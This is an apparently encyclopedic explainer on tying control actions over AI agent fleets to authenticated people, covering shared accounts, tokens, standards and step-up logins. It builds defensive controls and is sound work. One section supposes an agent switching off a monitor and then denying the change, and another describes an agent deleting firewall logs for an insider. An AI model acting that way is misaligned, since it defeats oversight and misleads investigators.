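# Operator identity in AI oversight: tying control actions to authenticated people

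## Control actions, accounts and what a login proves

Many organisations now run software agents, which are programs, often built on large language models, that choose their own steps towards a goal with little human supervision. People oversee these agents through a fairly small set of commands, which approve a proposed action, change a limit, or pause, resume or shut down the agents. Operator identity concerns who gave such a command and how anyone can establish this afterwards, including whether the record identifies a particular person who logged in or only a password that a whole team uses. The problem is older than AI, and much of its vocabulary comes from the guidelines of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency.

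Suppose an engineer called Maria is on call one night for a company that uses a fleet of agents to deploy software to its servers. At 02:10 a release fails and a monitoring rule pauses the fleet. Maria reads the alert, decides that the fault affects only one server, and resumes the fleet at 02:47. By morning the agents have pushed a broken version to several hundred machines, and someone opens the log to find out what happened. The entry for 02:47 contains the command, the time and an account name, which could be Maria's own account or "ops-admin", an account whose password eleven people know.

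Software deployment is a realistic setting for agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft on how existing identity standards might apply to agents, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) list it among the uses they may study.

### Control actions and ordinary actions

A control action is a command that changes what an autonomous system may do or is doing, such as resuming the fleet. An operator is a person entitled to issue one. Ordinary actions are the work that agents do within bounds someone has already set, such as copying a build to a server, running its tests and restarting a process.

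Whether a command is a control action depends on its effect, not on who sends it. An agent that raises its own limit or approves another agent's request has issued a control action, and much of the dispute is about whether agents should be able to do this. An agent's request for permission is ordinary work, but the answer is a control action. Companies also differ in what they let agents do without approval. Booth and colleagues describe a range from human approval of an agent's actions to autonomous action in response to an input, so the same deployment may need someone's approval at one firm but not at another.

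The distinction matters mostly because control actions are much rarer than ordinary ones. The fleet might take forty thousand ordinary actions in a night and receive three control actions. It is feasible to look for the person behind each of the three, but not behind each of the forty thousand. It is also more useful, since every deployment after 02:47 went ahead because of a single resume action.

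### Identification, authentication, authorisation, accountability

Everyday speech runs these four together, and Maria's case pulls them apart.

Identification is the claim to be someone or something in particular. NIST's *Glossary* defines an identifier as a data object that belongs to one entity and never to any other in the same context. Maria's username and "ops-admin" both meet this definition, but "ops-admin" identifies an account rather than a person.

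Authentication checks that whoever presents an identity is the one it belongs to. Maria types a password and touches a hardware security key, and her company's identity provider (the system that authenticates its people and confirms their identity to other systems) checks both. The software that controls the fleet never receives the password and relies on the result of the provider's check. NIST's *Digital Identity Model* describes this arrangement in general form.

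Authorisation is deciding what an authenticated identity may do. The fleet's software checks whether Maria is on tonight's rota and has permission to resume. She could authenticate successfully and still be refused if she were on call for a different system. The "ops-admin" account holds every permission, so the check succeeds without establishing who is using the account.

Accountability comes afterwards, and NIST has several definitions of it. Under most of them, the actions of an "entity" must be traceable uniquely to that entity. Another calls for a trail to individuals "who may then be held responsible for their actions". Software can satisfy the first wording but hardly the second. Which definition a company needs depends on why it wants the trail. NIST lists purposes that include fault isolation, recovery after an incident, deterrence and legal action. An account name is often enough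 to isolate a fault, since it shows which route the bad command took, but deterrence and legal action need a trail that leads to a person.

### The account behind the command

NIST's catalogue of security controls, from which organisations select safeguards, gives ten examples of account types, including individual, guest and emergency accounts. Four kinds cover most of the accounts that can issue a control action: personal, shared, service and agent accounts. The format of a log entry does little to distinguish them. The catalogue says an audit record should establish what happened, when, where, from what source and with what outcome, along with the identity of any individuals, subjects or other entities involved. A process identifier can meet the identity requirement, so both versions of Maria's entry are well formed.

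A personal account belongs to one person. A log entry under Maria's username shows that the command arrived with her account's credentials. The documentation for AWS, Amazon's cloud business, uses similar wording, describing a sample log entry with the name Alice as a request "made with the credentials of" that user. The entry tells the investigator whom to call, and Maria can then explain what she saw at 02:47 or say that she was asleep. But the entry cannot show whether she or something else used her account, and agents have made that doubt more pressing. Engineers often run agents on their own machines under their own logins. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on identity practice for agents, warns that this lets the agent impersonate the user, which means acting under the user's identity so that the record shows only that identity. If such an agent had resumed the fleet, the log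 would show the same username as if Maria had done it.

A shared account is one whose credentials several people or programs use. A log entry under "ops-admin" narrows the possible users to those who had the password, provided somebody kept a list of them and changed the password whenever an engineer left. NIST cites a "lack of accountability" with such accounts and lists them among the types that organisations may wish to prohibit. It does not ban them, and its catalogue includes a remedy, which is to authenticate each person individually before letting them into the shared account. Audit records can then include that person's identity as well.

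AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* describes a way to trace actions taken under a shared role to the person or application responsible. A role is a set of permissions that people or programs take on for a session. Administrators can require whoever takes on the role to supply a string, the "source identity", that identifies the person or application. The string appears in the log, carries over if the session switches to another role, and cannot change during the session. A company can therefore let several people share a role and still record who used it. But the string is only as reliable as the step that sets it, and a careless script could enter the same name for everyone.

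A service account belongs to software. NIST does not include service accounts in its list of account types to consider prohibiting, which is understandable because programs have to log in as something. The difficulty starts when a person acts through one. Suppose Maria clicks "resume" on a web dashboard, and the dashboard passes the command to the fleet under its own account, "dashboard-svc". The fleet's log shows that the dashboard sent the command. Maria's name, if it was recorded at all, is in the dashboard's log, and the investigator has to match the two logs by timestamp. In the same catalogue, NIST asks organisations to associate each user's unique identity with the processes that act for that user, which this arrangement fails to do.

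An agent may also have its own account, with credentials that no person or other agent uses. NIST favours this, with the agent's identity bound to that of the user or system operating it. An entry under "deploy-agent-14" would show that software issued the resume command. It would show whether a person told the agent to do so only if it recorded delegation, meaning that the agent acts for someone under its own identity and the record shows both.

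All of this assumes that nobody has tampered with the log. NIST points out that people with privileged access who are under audit can suppress or alter the records, and its catalogue includes the option of keeping them on a physically separate system. If Maria administers the log server, an entry that clears her is weak evidence. The catalogue also sets a higher standard, non-repudiation, for cases where someone may later deny having acted. It requires "irrefutable evidence" that an individual, or a process acting for one, performed a given action, such as an approval. An ordinary log entry falls well short of that standard, and organisations get such evidence from techniques like digital signatures.

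### Bearer credentials

Maria might not have logged in. Many on-call teams keep a short script for restarting things, and it works because it contains an API key, a secret string that a program attaches to its requests so that another program will accept them.

An API key is a bearer credential, which means it works for anyone who holds it. The standard definition comes from Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, which covers tokens, the signed and time-limited statements that systems accept as evidence of identity or permission. Anyone who holds a bearer token can use it in any way that any other holder can, without proving that they also hold a cryptographic key. Signing a token prevents forgery but doesn't stop a second holder from presenting an exact copy.

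If the log shows that a certain key resumed the fleet, the morning's investigator learns only that someone or something had the key. Google Cloud's *Why and when to use API keys* states that such keys identify the calling project, not the calling user. Google Cloud explains that an unbound key supplies only a project, for billing and quotas. A key bound to a service account also carries that account's identity and permissions, but the account still represents software rather than a person. The investigator can infer from the network address and the hour that the request probably came from Maria's laptop, but this evidence is circumstantial, and the inference fails if the script runs on a server that the whole team uses.

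No one can be confident of who holds a key, either. NIST notes that keys and tokens are often stored unprotected in configuration files, markdown notes and logs. A coding agent may well read these files while working.

A partial remedy is to require the sender to prove possession of a private key along with the token, so that a stolen token is useless by itself. NIST recommends one such protocol, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, against many kinds of token theft. The log then contains good evidence of which cryptographic key was used, and therefore often of which machine, but no evidence of who or what was operating the machine.

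### The limits of a login

Suppose Maria logged in properly at the start of her shift at 22:05, using her password and security key, and then worked in her browser under her own account. At 02:47, a resume command was sent under that login.

A login proves only that the person logging in controls an authenticator (a password, a phone, a security key) that belongs to the account. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) describes authentication as establishing that someone "is in control of the secrets used to authenticate". It defines three levels of assurance, which give basic, high and very high confidence in that control. The top level requires a cryptographic key that nobody can export from its device. If Maria lent a colleague her security key and told him the password, every check would still succeed. The guidelines are designed to address theft rather than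 willful sharing, which in most cases very few technical controls can detect or prevent.

By 02:47, nearly five hours had passed since Maria logged in at 22:05. After a login, the browser stores a session secret, typically in a cookie, and sends it with each request so that she doesn't have to log in again. Temoshok and colleagues prefer this to constant logins, which drive people to workarounds, and they combine it with time limits and periodic reauthentication. But the fleet's software had evidence only that some program held the secret issued at login, and an attacker can take over a session after a genuine login. Access tokens, which let an application act on a person's behalf, can make the time between login and action even longer, because they may stay valid long after the person has left. The guidelines therefore forbid services from treating a token alone as a sign that the user is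 present.

The guidelines do have a concept of intent, but it covers only the act of logging in. A login demonstrates authentication intent if it requires an explicit response each time, such as pressing a button; a phone camera that happens to catch the user's face does not qualify. The purpose is to make it harder for malicious software to use an authenticator without its owner's knowledge. Maria's touch on the key at 22:05 is evidence that she meant to log in then, but not that she meant to resume the fleet. NIST's glossary gives the example of a bank customer who has genuinely logged in, clicks a malicious link in an email while the session is open, and unintentionally authorises a large transfer.

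A login proves even less about what the operator understood. It cannot show whether Maria read the alert, whether the dashboard described the fault correctly, or whether she thought she was restarting one agent and not the whole fleet. NIST worries that people who face a stream of permission requests learn to click "allow" by reflex. Step-up authentication, which asks for a fresh or stronger login just before a sensitive action, would cut the five hours between Maria's login and her action to a few seconds. This would help with stale sessions, but it would not show what she understood.

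People disagree about how much of this is worth fixing, and how. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues were still asking the public how to ensure non-repudiation for agents' actions and "binding back to human authorization". Some people think every control action should have a named, authenticated person behind it. Others would give each agent a separate identity and record which person delegated to it. A third group trusts individual approvals less and would have people set standing rules in advance for the system to enforce. The three groups disagree on four questions: how much harm shared and service credentials have done in practice; whether a system can tell a person's approval from an agent's; whether stopping a system, as opposed to resuming it, should require a login at all; and whether a name in the log assigns responsibility to someone who had the authority to decide otherwise.

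## The case for a named person behind every control action

Requiring a named, authenticated person behind every control action extends to AI a rule that security standards have applied to other computer systems for years. The requirement helps investigators find out what happened, discourages employees from abusing their access, lets a company cut off one employee who leaves, allows software to check that the person is qualified and on duty, and stops an agent from approving its own requests. A company could accept some of these five arguments and reject others. A shared account such as "ops-admin" weakens the first three. It also makes rules about who is qualified or on duty unenforceable, and lets an agent that can use the account approve its own requests.

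### Finding and deterring the person responsible

Knowing who acted lets the investigator ask that person why the fault seemed to affect only one server. The company needs that explanation to prevent a repeat, and the log doesn't contain it. NIST calls attribution critical because it lets investigators reconstruct events. NIST is discussing information that moves between systems, but the point applies just as well to commands.

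The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), the rulebook for businesses that handle card payments, goes further, saying that when several people share credentials, it "becomes impossible to trace system access and activities to an individual". That is true of the log alone, but too strong for a whole investigation, which can use other evidence. Eleven people know the "ops-admin" password, but only one of them was on call at 02:47, and she would probably admit to resuming the fleet if asked. NIST also suggests comparing logins with records of who was in the building. These methods work reasonably well for honest mistakes but badly when someone lies, and they take time, which matters if the agents are still pushing out a broken version. Those are the cases where a company most needs to know who acted.

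Deterrence depends on attribution, since an employee who expects the log to identify them has a reason not to misuse a command. A shared account like "ops-admin" lowers the expected chance of discovery, though not to zero. If it has full permissions, it also undoes much of the deterrent effect of personal accounts, because an engineer who wants to sabotage a release can use it instead of logging in under her own name.

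Deterrence is nevertheless the weakest of the five arguments when applied to agents. Neither NIST nor the PCI council gives a figure for how many insiders a named log deters. Deterrence doesn't prevent honest errors or stop outsiders with stolen passwords. It also has no obvious effect on an agent, which has no job or reputation to lose. Two-person control, which requires two authorised people to approve a command, is a more direct option for companies that worry mainly about insiders.

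### Removing people and restricting roles

If Maria has her own account, an administrator can disable it when she leaves the company without affecting her colleagues. If she shares the "ops-admin" account with ten colleagues, the administrator has to change the password, give them the new one and update every script that contains the old one. NIST requires organisations to have a process for this. FedRAMP's *Identification and Authentication*, the current rules of the US government's programme for vetting cloud services, also requires organisations to change the credentials of a group account whenever its membership changes.

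A company can therefore still revoke one person's access to a shared account, but doing so is harder, which gives people a reason to put it off. Delay matters most when the revocation is urgent. A NIST control calls for organisations to disable an individual's account within a set time of discovering that the person poses a significant risk. If that person is one of the eleven who share "ops-admin", the company can lock them out of it only by locking out the other ten as well, possibly in the middle of an incident.

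Personal accounts don't solve the whole problem either. If Maria copied a service account's API key to her laptop, the key still works after the company disables her account, because it never depended on that account. And if the company let an agent run under her login, disabling her account also stops the agent, which tempts somebody to leave the account active.

Shared accounts most clearly get in the way when permission depends on a person's competence and role. Suppose the company allows only engineers who have completed training on the release system and are on tonight's rota to resume the fleet. The fleet's software can enforce this rule only if it can identify the person making the request, and a login as "ops-admin" shows only that someone has the password. A shared account also prevents software from enforcing separation of duties, which NIST describes as dividing functions among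 different people so that nobody can abuse them without an accomplice. The software cannot check that two duties belong to two people if both log in with the same account.

A company can still enforce a crude version of the rule by creating one shared account for each role. Trainees then get a password that lets them view the fleet but not resume it, and the company can restrict each account to certain hours. But this leaves enforcement to whoever hands out the passwords. Shared accounts also can't enforce conditions on individuals, such as requiring current training or barring the engineer who wrote a release from approving it.

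Such checks need more than a name. Somebody also has to keep the rota and training records up to date and connect them to the software. Otherwise the system can verify that a command came from Maria but can't check whether she should have given it.

### Keeping agents from approving their own requests

An approval step is useful only if whoever makes a request cannot also approve it. The simplest way to check this is to compare the identity on the request with the identity on the approval. If an operator named Maria and the deployment agent share the account "ops-admin", the two identities always match, so the software must either reject every approval or let the agent approve its own requests.

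Strictly, this argument supports reserving approval for credentials that only people can use. It does not show that each credential must belong to a named person, so it proves less than its supporters want, even if it looks like the strongest argument for AI oversight. Eleven engineers who shared one hardware key and kept it in a locked drawer would stop the agent just as well, although nobody would know which engineer had approved what. And a personal account offers no protection if the agent runs on Maria's laptop inside her session. Named accounts still help in practice because teams tend to leave shared passwords in scripts and configuration files, where agents can read them, whereas people tend to keep their own security keys with them.

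### The rule before AI

None of the older standards mentions agents, and all of them allow more exceptions than a slogan like "no shared accounts" suggests.

NIST's base control, IA-2, requires an organisation to identify and authenticate each user uniquely, except where it has authorised people to use a group credential without logging in individually. IA-2(5) removes this exemption by requiring an individual login first, but myctrl.tools' *IA-2(5) Individual Authentication With Group Authentication* places that control in the baseline for high-impact systems. On a less critical system, an organisation could let eleven people use "ops-admin" and still comply with IA-2, though the account management control, AC-2, would require it to specify that it allows shared accounts.

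The non-repudiation control, AU-10, is similarly flexible because each organisation chooses which actions it covers. A company could include "resume the fleet", or it could cover very few actions.

The payment card standard is stricter. Requirement 8.2.1 requires a unique ID for every user, with the stated objective that "all actions by all users are attributable to an individual". The PCI Security Standards Council's *Does PCI DSS Requirement 8.2.2 allow users to share authentication credentials?* explains that people may use shared credentials only in exceptional circumstances and only for as long as those circumstances last. Someone must document the business reason, management must explicitly approve the use, and the system must confirm the individual's identity before granting access. Every action must still be attributable to one person. The council's example of an exception is an emergency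 in which every other way of logging in has failed. For such cases it suggests a password vault, software that holds the shared password and can confirm and record who takes it out.

Requirement 8.6.1, reproduced by WithPCI, treats service accounts in nearly the same way, but only if people can log in to them interactively, meaning they can open a session and type commands as though the account were their own. Schellman, a compliance firm, also describes 8.2.2 and 8.6.1 as covering service accounts with interactive logins. The six conditions therefore apply to an engineer who logs in as "dashboard-svc" and types "resume", but not to Maria, who clicks a button on the dashboard and never logs in to the service account. Maria is still a user, so the general rule requires that her actions be attributable to her, but the company has to work out for itself how to pass her name from the dashboard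 to the fleet.

Since 31 March 2025, the PCI Security Standards Council's standard has required businesses to give application and system accounts only the privileges they need to operate. An agent that deploys software doesn't need permission to approve its own deployments. The council also exempts accounts on shop tills that can reach only one card number at a time, evidently because it judged that a name matters less where an account can do little harm. The same reasoning supports looking for a person behind control actions but not behind every file an agent copies.

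The closest precedent comes from factories and power stations. *Industrial communication networks* (2013), the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for industrial control systems, contains one requirement on identifying and authenticating human users and another on non-repudiation. The Art of Service's *Human User Identification and Authentication* paraphrases the first as requiring that the system be able to identify and authenticate all human users on every interface, including operator screens, engineering workstations and remote connections. O'Reilly's *Appendix 5 Additions to the IEC 62433 Standard* lists unique identification as an enhancement to this basic requirement, which implies that a control room whose operators share one login can satisfy the basic version. The companion standard for individual components requires unique identification from the second of four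 security levels.

### Accounts and commands

A sceptic could object that these rules are mostly about who may read data or access an account, and that commanding autonomous systems is a different problem. The payment card standard, for example, exists to protect card numbers, and even its exemption for shop tills depends on how many card numbers an account can access.

The rules cover more than access, though. The PCI conditions for shared credentials apply to every action someone takes with them, not only to the login. NIST requires organisations to prevent unauthorised users from carrying out privileged functions, which include disabling, circumventing or altering security controls. A further control requires organisations to log every use of these functions. Raising an agent's limits or switching off its monitoring easily counts as a privileged function. The industrial standard applies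 to people who start and stop machinery from a screen, which is probably the closest older equivalent to a control action.

The objection is more convincing about what the rules leave out. They were designed for settings where knowing who gave a command tells you roughly what that person did. After Maria resumed the fleet, the agents chose thousands of steps that she neither specified nor saw. NIST's requirement to associate a user's identity with the processes that act for that user would attach her name to all of them. The record would correctly trace the steps to her command, but it would misleadingly suggest that she chose them.

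In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from the other Five Eyes countries (the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) published guidance on AI agents. They wrote that governance mechanisms for human actors "do not always translate effectively to autonomous AI agents". The older rules for human actors are a good precedent for making the people who issue control actions log in individually, but they give little help in deciding which of an agent's actions should wait for a person's approval.

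### Rules written for AI

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to requiring a named person by law, but only for a very small class of systems. Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, which means recognising people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Article 12(3)(d) requires the system's log to identify those people. The two-person check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

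These two duties concern checking a result and would not apply to someone who paused the same system, resumed it or changed its settings. Article 12(3)(d) also doesn't specify how the system should confirm that the people in its log are who they claim to be, so a typed name might arguably be enough.

Article 26(2) is broader and requires organisations that use any high-risk AI system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. This puts the argument from competence and role into law, but it governs whom an organisation appoints, so an organisation could appoint Maria and still let her work through "ops-admin". The original text applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but amendments in 2026 postponed the start date for high-risk systems.

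The Five Eyes guidance is not legally binding, but it deals directly with agents and treats accountability as a risk in its own right. In one of its scenarios, several agents handle a payment, an error occurs, and fragmented logs make it hard to tell which component or design choice caused it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations state clearly who is responsible for errors and give each agent a distinct identity with its own cryptographic keys. They also recommend that organisations keep a register of approved agents, refuse access to any agent that isn't on it, and prohibit agents from changing their own privileges.

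The agencies' recommendations on approval fall just short of the named-person view. They say agents should not carry out high-impact actions, such as system resets or the deletion of critical records, without prior human approval, and that requests to delete logs should be quarantined until a human has reviewed and approved them. But the guidance does not require the human who approves to log in individually, so a click from a shared account would seem to satisfy it. For moderate-stakes actions, the agencies accept approval by several agents, and they add a human only when the stakes are high. Anyone who wants a named person behind every control action has to regard approval by agents alone as a mistake, at least where it changes what another agent may do.

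Another scenario in the guidance shows why the identity of the person giving an instruction matters as much as the agent's. A company gives an agent wide access so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its own permissions allow it to delete the logs and nothing checks whether the insider has the same permissions. A log that recorded only the agent's identity would make the deletion look legitimate.

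Commercial guidance is more explicit about recording who made each decision. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends logging each approval with the reviewer's identity, the operation under review, the decision, and when the reviewer received and answered the request. It also recommends requiring approval only for riskier actions, partly because reviewers who see every action start approving by reflex.

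The guidance also shows how easily the reviewer's name can get lost. In one design AWS describes, an agent's workflow pauses and sends a request to an approval application. The application then reports the reviewer's decision to the workflow using its own credentials. The workflow therefore receives the application's identity instead of the reviewer's, much as Maria's fleet received "dashboard-svc". To address this, AWS has the application log who decided and why, so that an investigator can read that log alongside the workflow's record. This works, provided the application authenticated the reviewer properly and nobody has altered its log.

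### When an agent weakens its own monitoring

An approval rule would also have to cope with vague instructions. Suppose Maria tells the deployment agent to finish a delayed release, and the agent takes this as permission to switch off a monitor that keeps interrupting the work. When the investigator asks the next morning, the agent denies having changed anything.

Requiring explicit approval would remove the ambiguity about permission. If nobody could reduce monitoring without an approval that specified the monitor, the change and how long it would last, an instruction to finish a release would not count, however generously the agent read it. An approval from "ops-admin" would remove the ambiguity too, because it would be just as explicit as one from a named person.

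The investigator could respond to the agent's denial by looking for the approval and asking the person named in it what they meant to allow. If a reliable log contained no approval, the investigator would know that no operator had authorised the change, whatever the agent claimed.

Neither benefit is worth much if the agent has permission to change the monitoring, because the agent then in effect decides whether it needs to ask for approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that system designers or operators make that decision and never delegate it to the AI system. In practice, this means removing the agent's permission to change the monitoring, so that the change cannot happen without someone else's approval. Even then, a tired operator could approve a request that made the change sound like routine maintenance. The log would hold a real name and a genuine login,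 and people would argue about what the operator had meant to approve instead of what the original instruction had allowed.

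## How single sign-on attaches a person to a control action

The fleet's log can record Maria's name only if the dashboard passes it from her login to the software that controls the agents. When the dashboard sends her command as "dashboard-svc", that software doesn't receive her name. Single sign-on lets people log in once at their identity provider and then use many systems. The provider issues signed tokens about Maria, and the dashboard can send one with her command so that her name reaches the software.

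*OpenID Connect Core 1.0 incorporating errata set 2* (Sakimura, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) defines OpenID Connect, a widely used protocol for single sign-on. It extends OAuth 2.0, which lets one program obtain limited access to another but by itself provides no information about how a person logged in. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has since adopted the protocol as an international recommendation, *OpenID Connect Core 1.0* (2025).

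### From login to log entry

Suppose the company has replaced Maria's password with a passkey, a cryptographic key that in her case never leaves her security key. Her command then takes seven steps.

1. At 22:05 Maria opens the dashboard, which redirects her browser to the identity provider. The redirect includes the dashboard's own identifier and the address to send her back to.
2. Maria unlocks her security key with a PIN and touches it. The provider checks the response, and the dashboard takes no part in this.
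3. The provider sends her browser back to the dashboard with an authorisation code, a short-lived string.
4. The dashboard sends the code directly to the provider, proves its own identity, and receives an ID token and an access token. Neither passes through the browser, where malicious software might read it.
5. The dashboard checks the ID token, which contains Maria's identifier and details of her login, and opens a session for her.
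6. Shortly before 02:47 Maria clicks "resume". The dashboard sends the command to the fleet's control system with the access token attached.
7. The control system checks the token, decides whether Maria may resume the fleet, carries out the command and writes the log entry.

The ID token is for the dashboard and the access token is for the control system. With "dashboard-svc", the control system had to rely on the dashboard to report who clicked. Now it receives a statement about Maria that the provider signed and the dashboard can't alter. But the dashboard holds her token, so someone who broke into it could send commands in her name that she never issued.

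In this example an access token lasts an hour, and the dashboard renews it in the background. Decoded, the token it sends in step 6 looks like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "24a9f1c7",
  "aud": "https://fleet.example.com",
  "client_id": "release-dashboard",
  "scope": "fleet:resume",
  "jti": "c41e9b07",
  "iat": 1794277980,
  "exp": 1794281580,
  "auth_time": 1794261900,
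  "acr": "phrh",
  "amr": ["hwk", "pin", "user"]
}
```

Each line is a claim, a piece of information that the provider asserts. The issuer, `iss`, is the company's identity provider, and the subject, `sub`, is the provider's identifier for Maria. The audience, `aud`, is the system that should accept the token, so a token for the payroll system doesn't work on the fleet. Times are in seconds since the start of 1970. The provider issued this token at 02:33 (`iat`), and it expires at 03:33 (`exp`).

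The `auth_time` claim records when Maria last logged in, at 22:05. *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Bertocci, 2021) defines a standard format in which this value stays the same each time the dashboard renews the token. A fourteen-minute-old token can therefore come from a login nearly five hours old, and the control system can work out both ages.

The last two claims describe the quality of the login. `acr` identifies a standard that the login met. The value `phrh` ("phishing-resistant hardware-protected") means that a malicious website can't learn enough to log in as Maria and that the secret she needs sits in protected hardware, according to the definition reproduced on self-issued.info, a blog on identity standards. At the other extreme, "0" means there is no confidence that the same person is there. `amr` lists the login methods used. *Authentication Method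 Reference Values* (Jones, Hunt and Nadalin, 2017) defines `hwk` as proof that the user holds a hardware-secured key, `pin` as a PIN that unlocks a key on the device, and `user` as a test that someone is present and interacting with it. It also warns that rules based on particular methods are brittle, because the appropriate methods change as attacks do. The control system should therefore base its rule on `acr` and keep `amr` for investigators.

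The control system has to establish that the token is valid before it checks whether Maria is on the rota. Bertocci requires it to check that the token is an access token, that the issuer is exactly the one it expects, that the audience includes the control system, that the signature matches one of the provider's published keys, and that the token hasn't expired.

### The identifier in the log

Maria's email address is a readable but unreliable way to identify her in the log, because companies reuse addresses. If she leaves and another Maria gets maria@example.com the following spring, anyone searching the log will attribute last November's outage to someone who hadn't joined yet. Addresses also change when people marry or companies rename themselves, and then one person's commands appear under two addresses.

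Sakimura and colleagues prohibit using email addresses, phone numbers, usernames and names as unique identifiers. The only stable identifier is the issuer and subject together. A provider must never reassign a subject to another person, but two providers could each have a "24a9f1c7", so the log needs both values. When an operator leaves, the pair is also one of the formats that systems can use to identify the person whose access should end.

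An investigator won't recognize Maria from "24a9f1c7", so the log should also show her name as it was at the time, for reading and not for matching. The company must also keep a record of who "24a9f1c7" was after it closes her account. Some providers give each application a different subject for the same person to protect privacy. The dashboard's log and the control system's log would then contain different identifiers for Maria, so a company that wants to match them has to turn this feature off for its internal systems.

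A useful log entry for 02:47 would contain the command and its result, the dashboard's identifier, the time and quality of the login, and the token's issuer, subject and serial number (`jti`). An investigator can use the serial number to look for the same token in the identity provider's records.

### Refusing service accounts

A service account's token can pass every check that a token is genuine. For example, a nightly script can use its own credentials to request an access token from the single sign-on provider, with no person involved, and the token will have the right issuer, the right audience and a valid signature.

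Under Bertocci's format, the subject of an access token issued without a user's involvement should identify the application, and `auth_time`, `acr` and `amr` belong only in tokens from a grant involving a user. A control system can use these differences to accept control actions only from people. It would accept an access token for a control action only if the issuer and subject are on its list of operators, `auth_time` and `acr` are present, and `client_id` is the dashboard or another program the company has approved for operators.

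The list provides most of the protection, because providers vary in how they lay out tokens for software. Authelia's *OpenID Connect 1.0 Nuances* explains that the subject in such a token should normally be the application's identifier, but that the specification doesn't guarantee this. In the GitHub discussion *Include sub claim in client credentials JWTs*, a maintainer of one identity server explains that his team left the subject out, partly because a claim that means different things in different tokens might confuse people. A rule such as "refuse the token if the subject equals the application" would not block those tokens.

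Requiring `auth_time` guards against a less likely case, in which a malicious application registers under the identifier of a powerful user. Bertocci warns that this can happen if applications can choose their own identifiers. An application called "24a9f1c7" would match Maria's entry on the list, but a token it obtained with its own credentials would have no login time. All three login claims are optional in the standard, so the control system will refuse real operators too until the company configures its provider to include them.

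The check on `client_id` deals with agents that hold a person's token. If Maria authorises a coding agent to work for her, the agent may receive a token with her subject, her login time and her `acr`, because she really did log in to authorise it. WorkOS's *Step-up authentication for AI agents* (2026), a tutorial from a company that sells login software, describes how every later request from such an agent arrives with the same credential and the same level of trust, whether it reads a record or deletes an environment. Only the program's identifier distinguishes this token from the one the dashboard sends. (Token exchange, which swaps one token for another, can record the agent as well as the person.)

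If the agent operates the dashboard in Maria's own browser, every claim in the token, including `client_id`, is the same as if Maria had clicked the button herself. The value `user` is evidence that someone touched the key at 22:05, and it will still be in the token the next morning.

### Asking for a fresh login

The control system can at least insist that the touch be recent. Bertocci and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol*, define how it does so. When Maria's command arrives with a login time of 22:05, the control system refuses it and replies with a challenge:

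```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer max_age="300", acr_values="phrh",
  error="insufficient_user_authentication"
```

The token is valid, but the login behind it doesn't meet the requirements for this command. `max_age` is the maximum age of the login in seconds, here 300 (five minutes), and `acr_values` is the required level of authentication. The dashboard sends Maria's browser back to the identity provider with the same two values. Her login is about 16,900 seconds old, so the provider must make her log in again even though her session is still open. She touches her key, and the dashboard receives a token with a new `auth_time` and resends the command. The control system accepts it at 02:47.

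The control system has to check the new token as carefully as the old one. In OpenID Connect, `acr_values` expresses a preference, and a provider that cannot meet it may return whatever level the current session has. Bertocci and Campbell recommend, but do not require, that providers return an error in that case, partly to keep the dashboard from repeatedly requesting tokens that the control system will refuse. A developer can request the higher standard in a line or two of code, as *Set the amr claim when using passkeys authentication in ASP.NET Core* (2026) demonstrates, but the request works only if the provider supports it.

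Choosing the maximum login age means balancing convenience against security. With five minutes, Maria can pause one group of agents and resume another without logging in twice, but anything else running in her session can also issue control actions during that time. A maximum of zero requires a login for every command, though the control system must still allow a few seconds for the new token to arrive. WorkOS sets the maximum to zero for deleting an environment and to 120 seconds for replacing all API keys or granting someone administrator access. It checks the age when the approval page loads and again when the person clicks. Only the second check provides protection, because people leave pages open.

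Asking an operator to log in again during a session works well in a browser but much less well through an agent. WorkOS found in August 2026 that very few of the programs that connect agents to tools could handle such a request. A program that doesn't understand it passes the model a generic error, and the model may then try another way to reach its goal. WorkOS's own software could not enforce a maximum login age in the login flow those programs use. Its workaround is to send the person to an ordinary web page to log in and approve the action, which keeps the login away from the agent.

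### Temporary roles and shared cloud roles

While a fresh login limits how old Maria's authentication can be, temporary role activation limits when she has permission at all. By default, her account can view the fleet but not command it. At the start of her shift she requests the fleet operator role, gives a reason and logs in again, and the identity provider grants the role until 06:00. Some companies would also require a colleague's approval. If an agent or a thief gets into her session on a Sunday when she isn't on call, the session has no permission to command the fleet. NIST calls this just-in-time access and notes that it isn't yet universally used.

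Activating the role is effectively a control action because it changes who can command the agents, so it needs the same protection as the resume command. Providers often put a person's roles in the access token, which can still list a role after it ends. If the dashboard renews Maria's token at 05:50, that token will list her as a fleet operator until 06:50, fifty minutes after her role ended. To avoid this, the provider can make the token expire when the role does, or the control system can look up the role when each command arrives.

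Maria's name can also get lost when the control system calls another service. Suppose it resumes the fleet by starting servers at AWS, using a role shared by all operators. AWS's log would then record only the role, unless the company also requires a "source identity" that names the operator. The identity provider can supply that name in the login that opens the AWS session, so that a script can't enter the wrong one by mistake.

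Since the string can't change during a session, the control system must open a separate session for each operator. If it used one session all day, every command would appear under the first operator's name. It should also close Maria's session once the servers have started and let the agents continue under their own accounts, so that her name doesn't appear on the night's forty thousand ordinary actions.

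### When an operator leaves

If the company dismisses Maria, it has to separately disable her accounts, end her open sessions and revoke the tokens that programs already hold for her.

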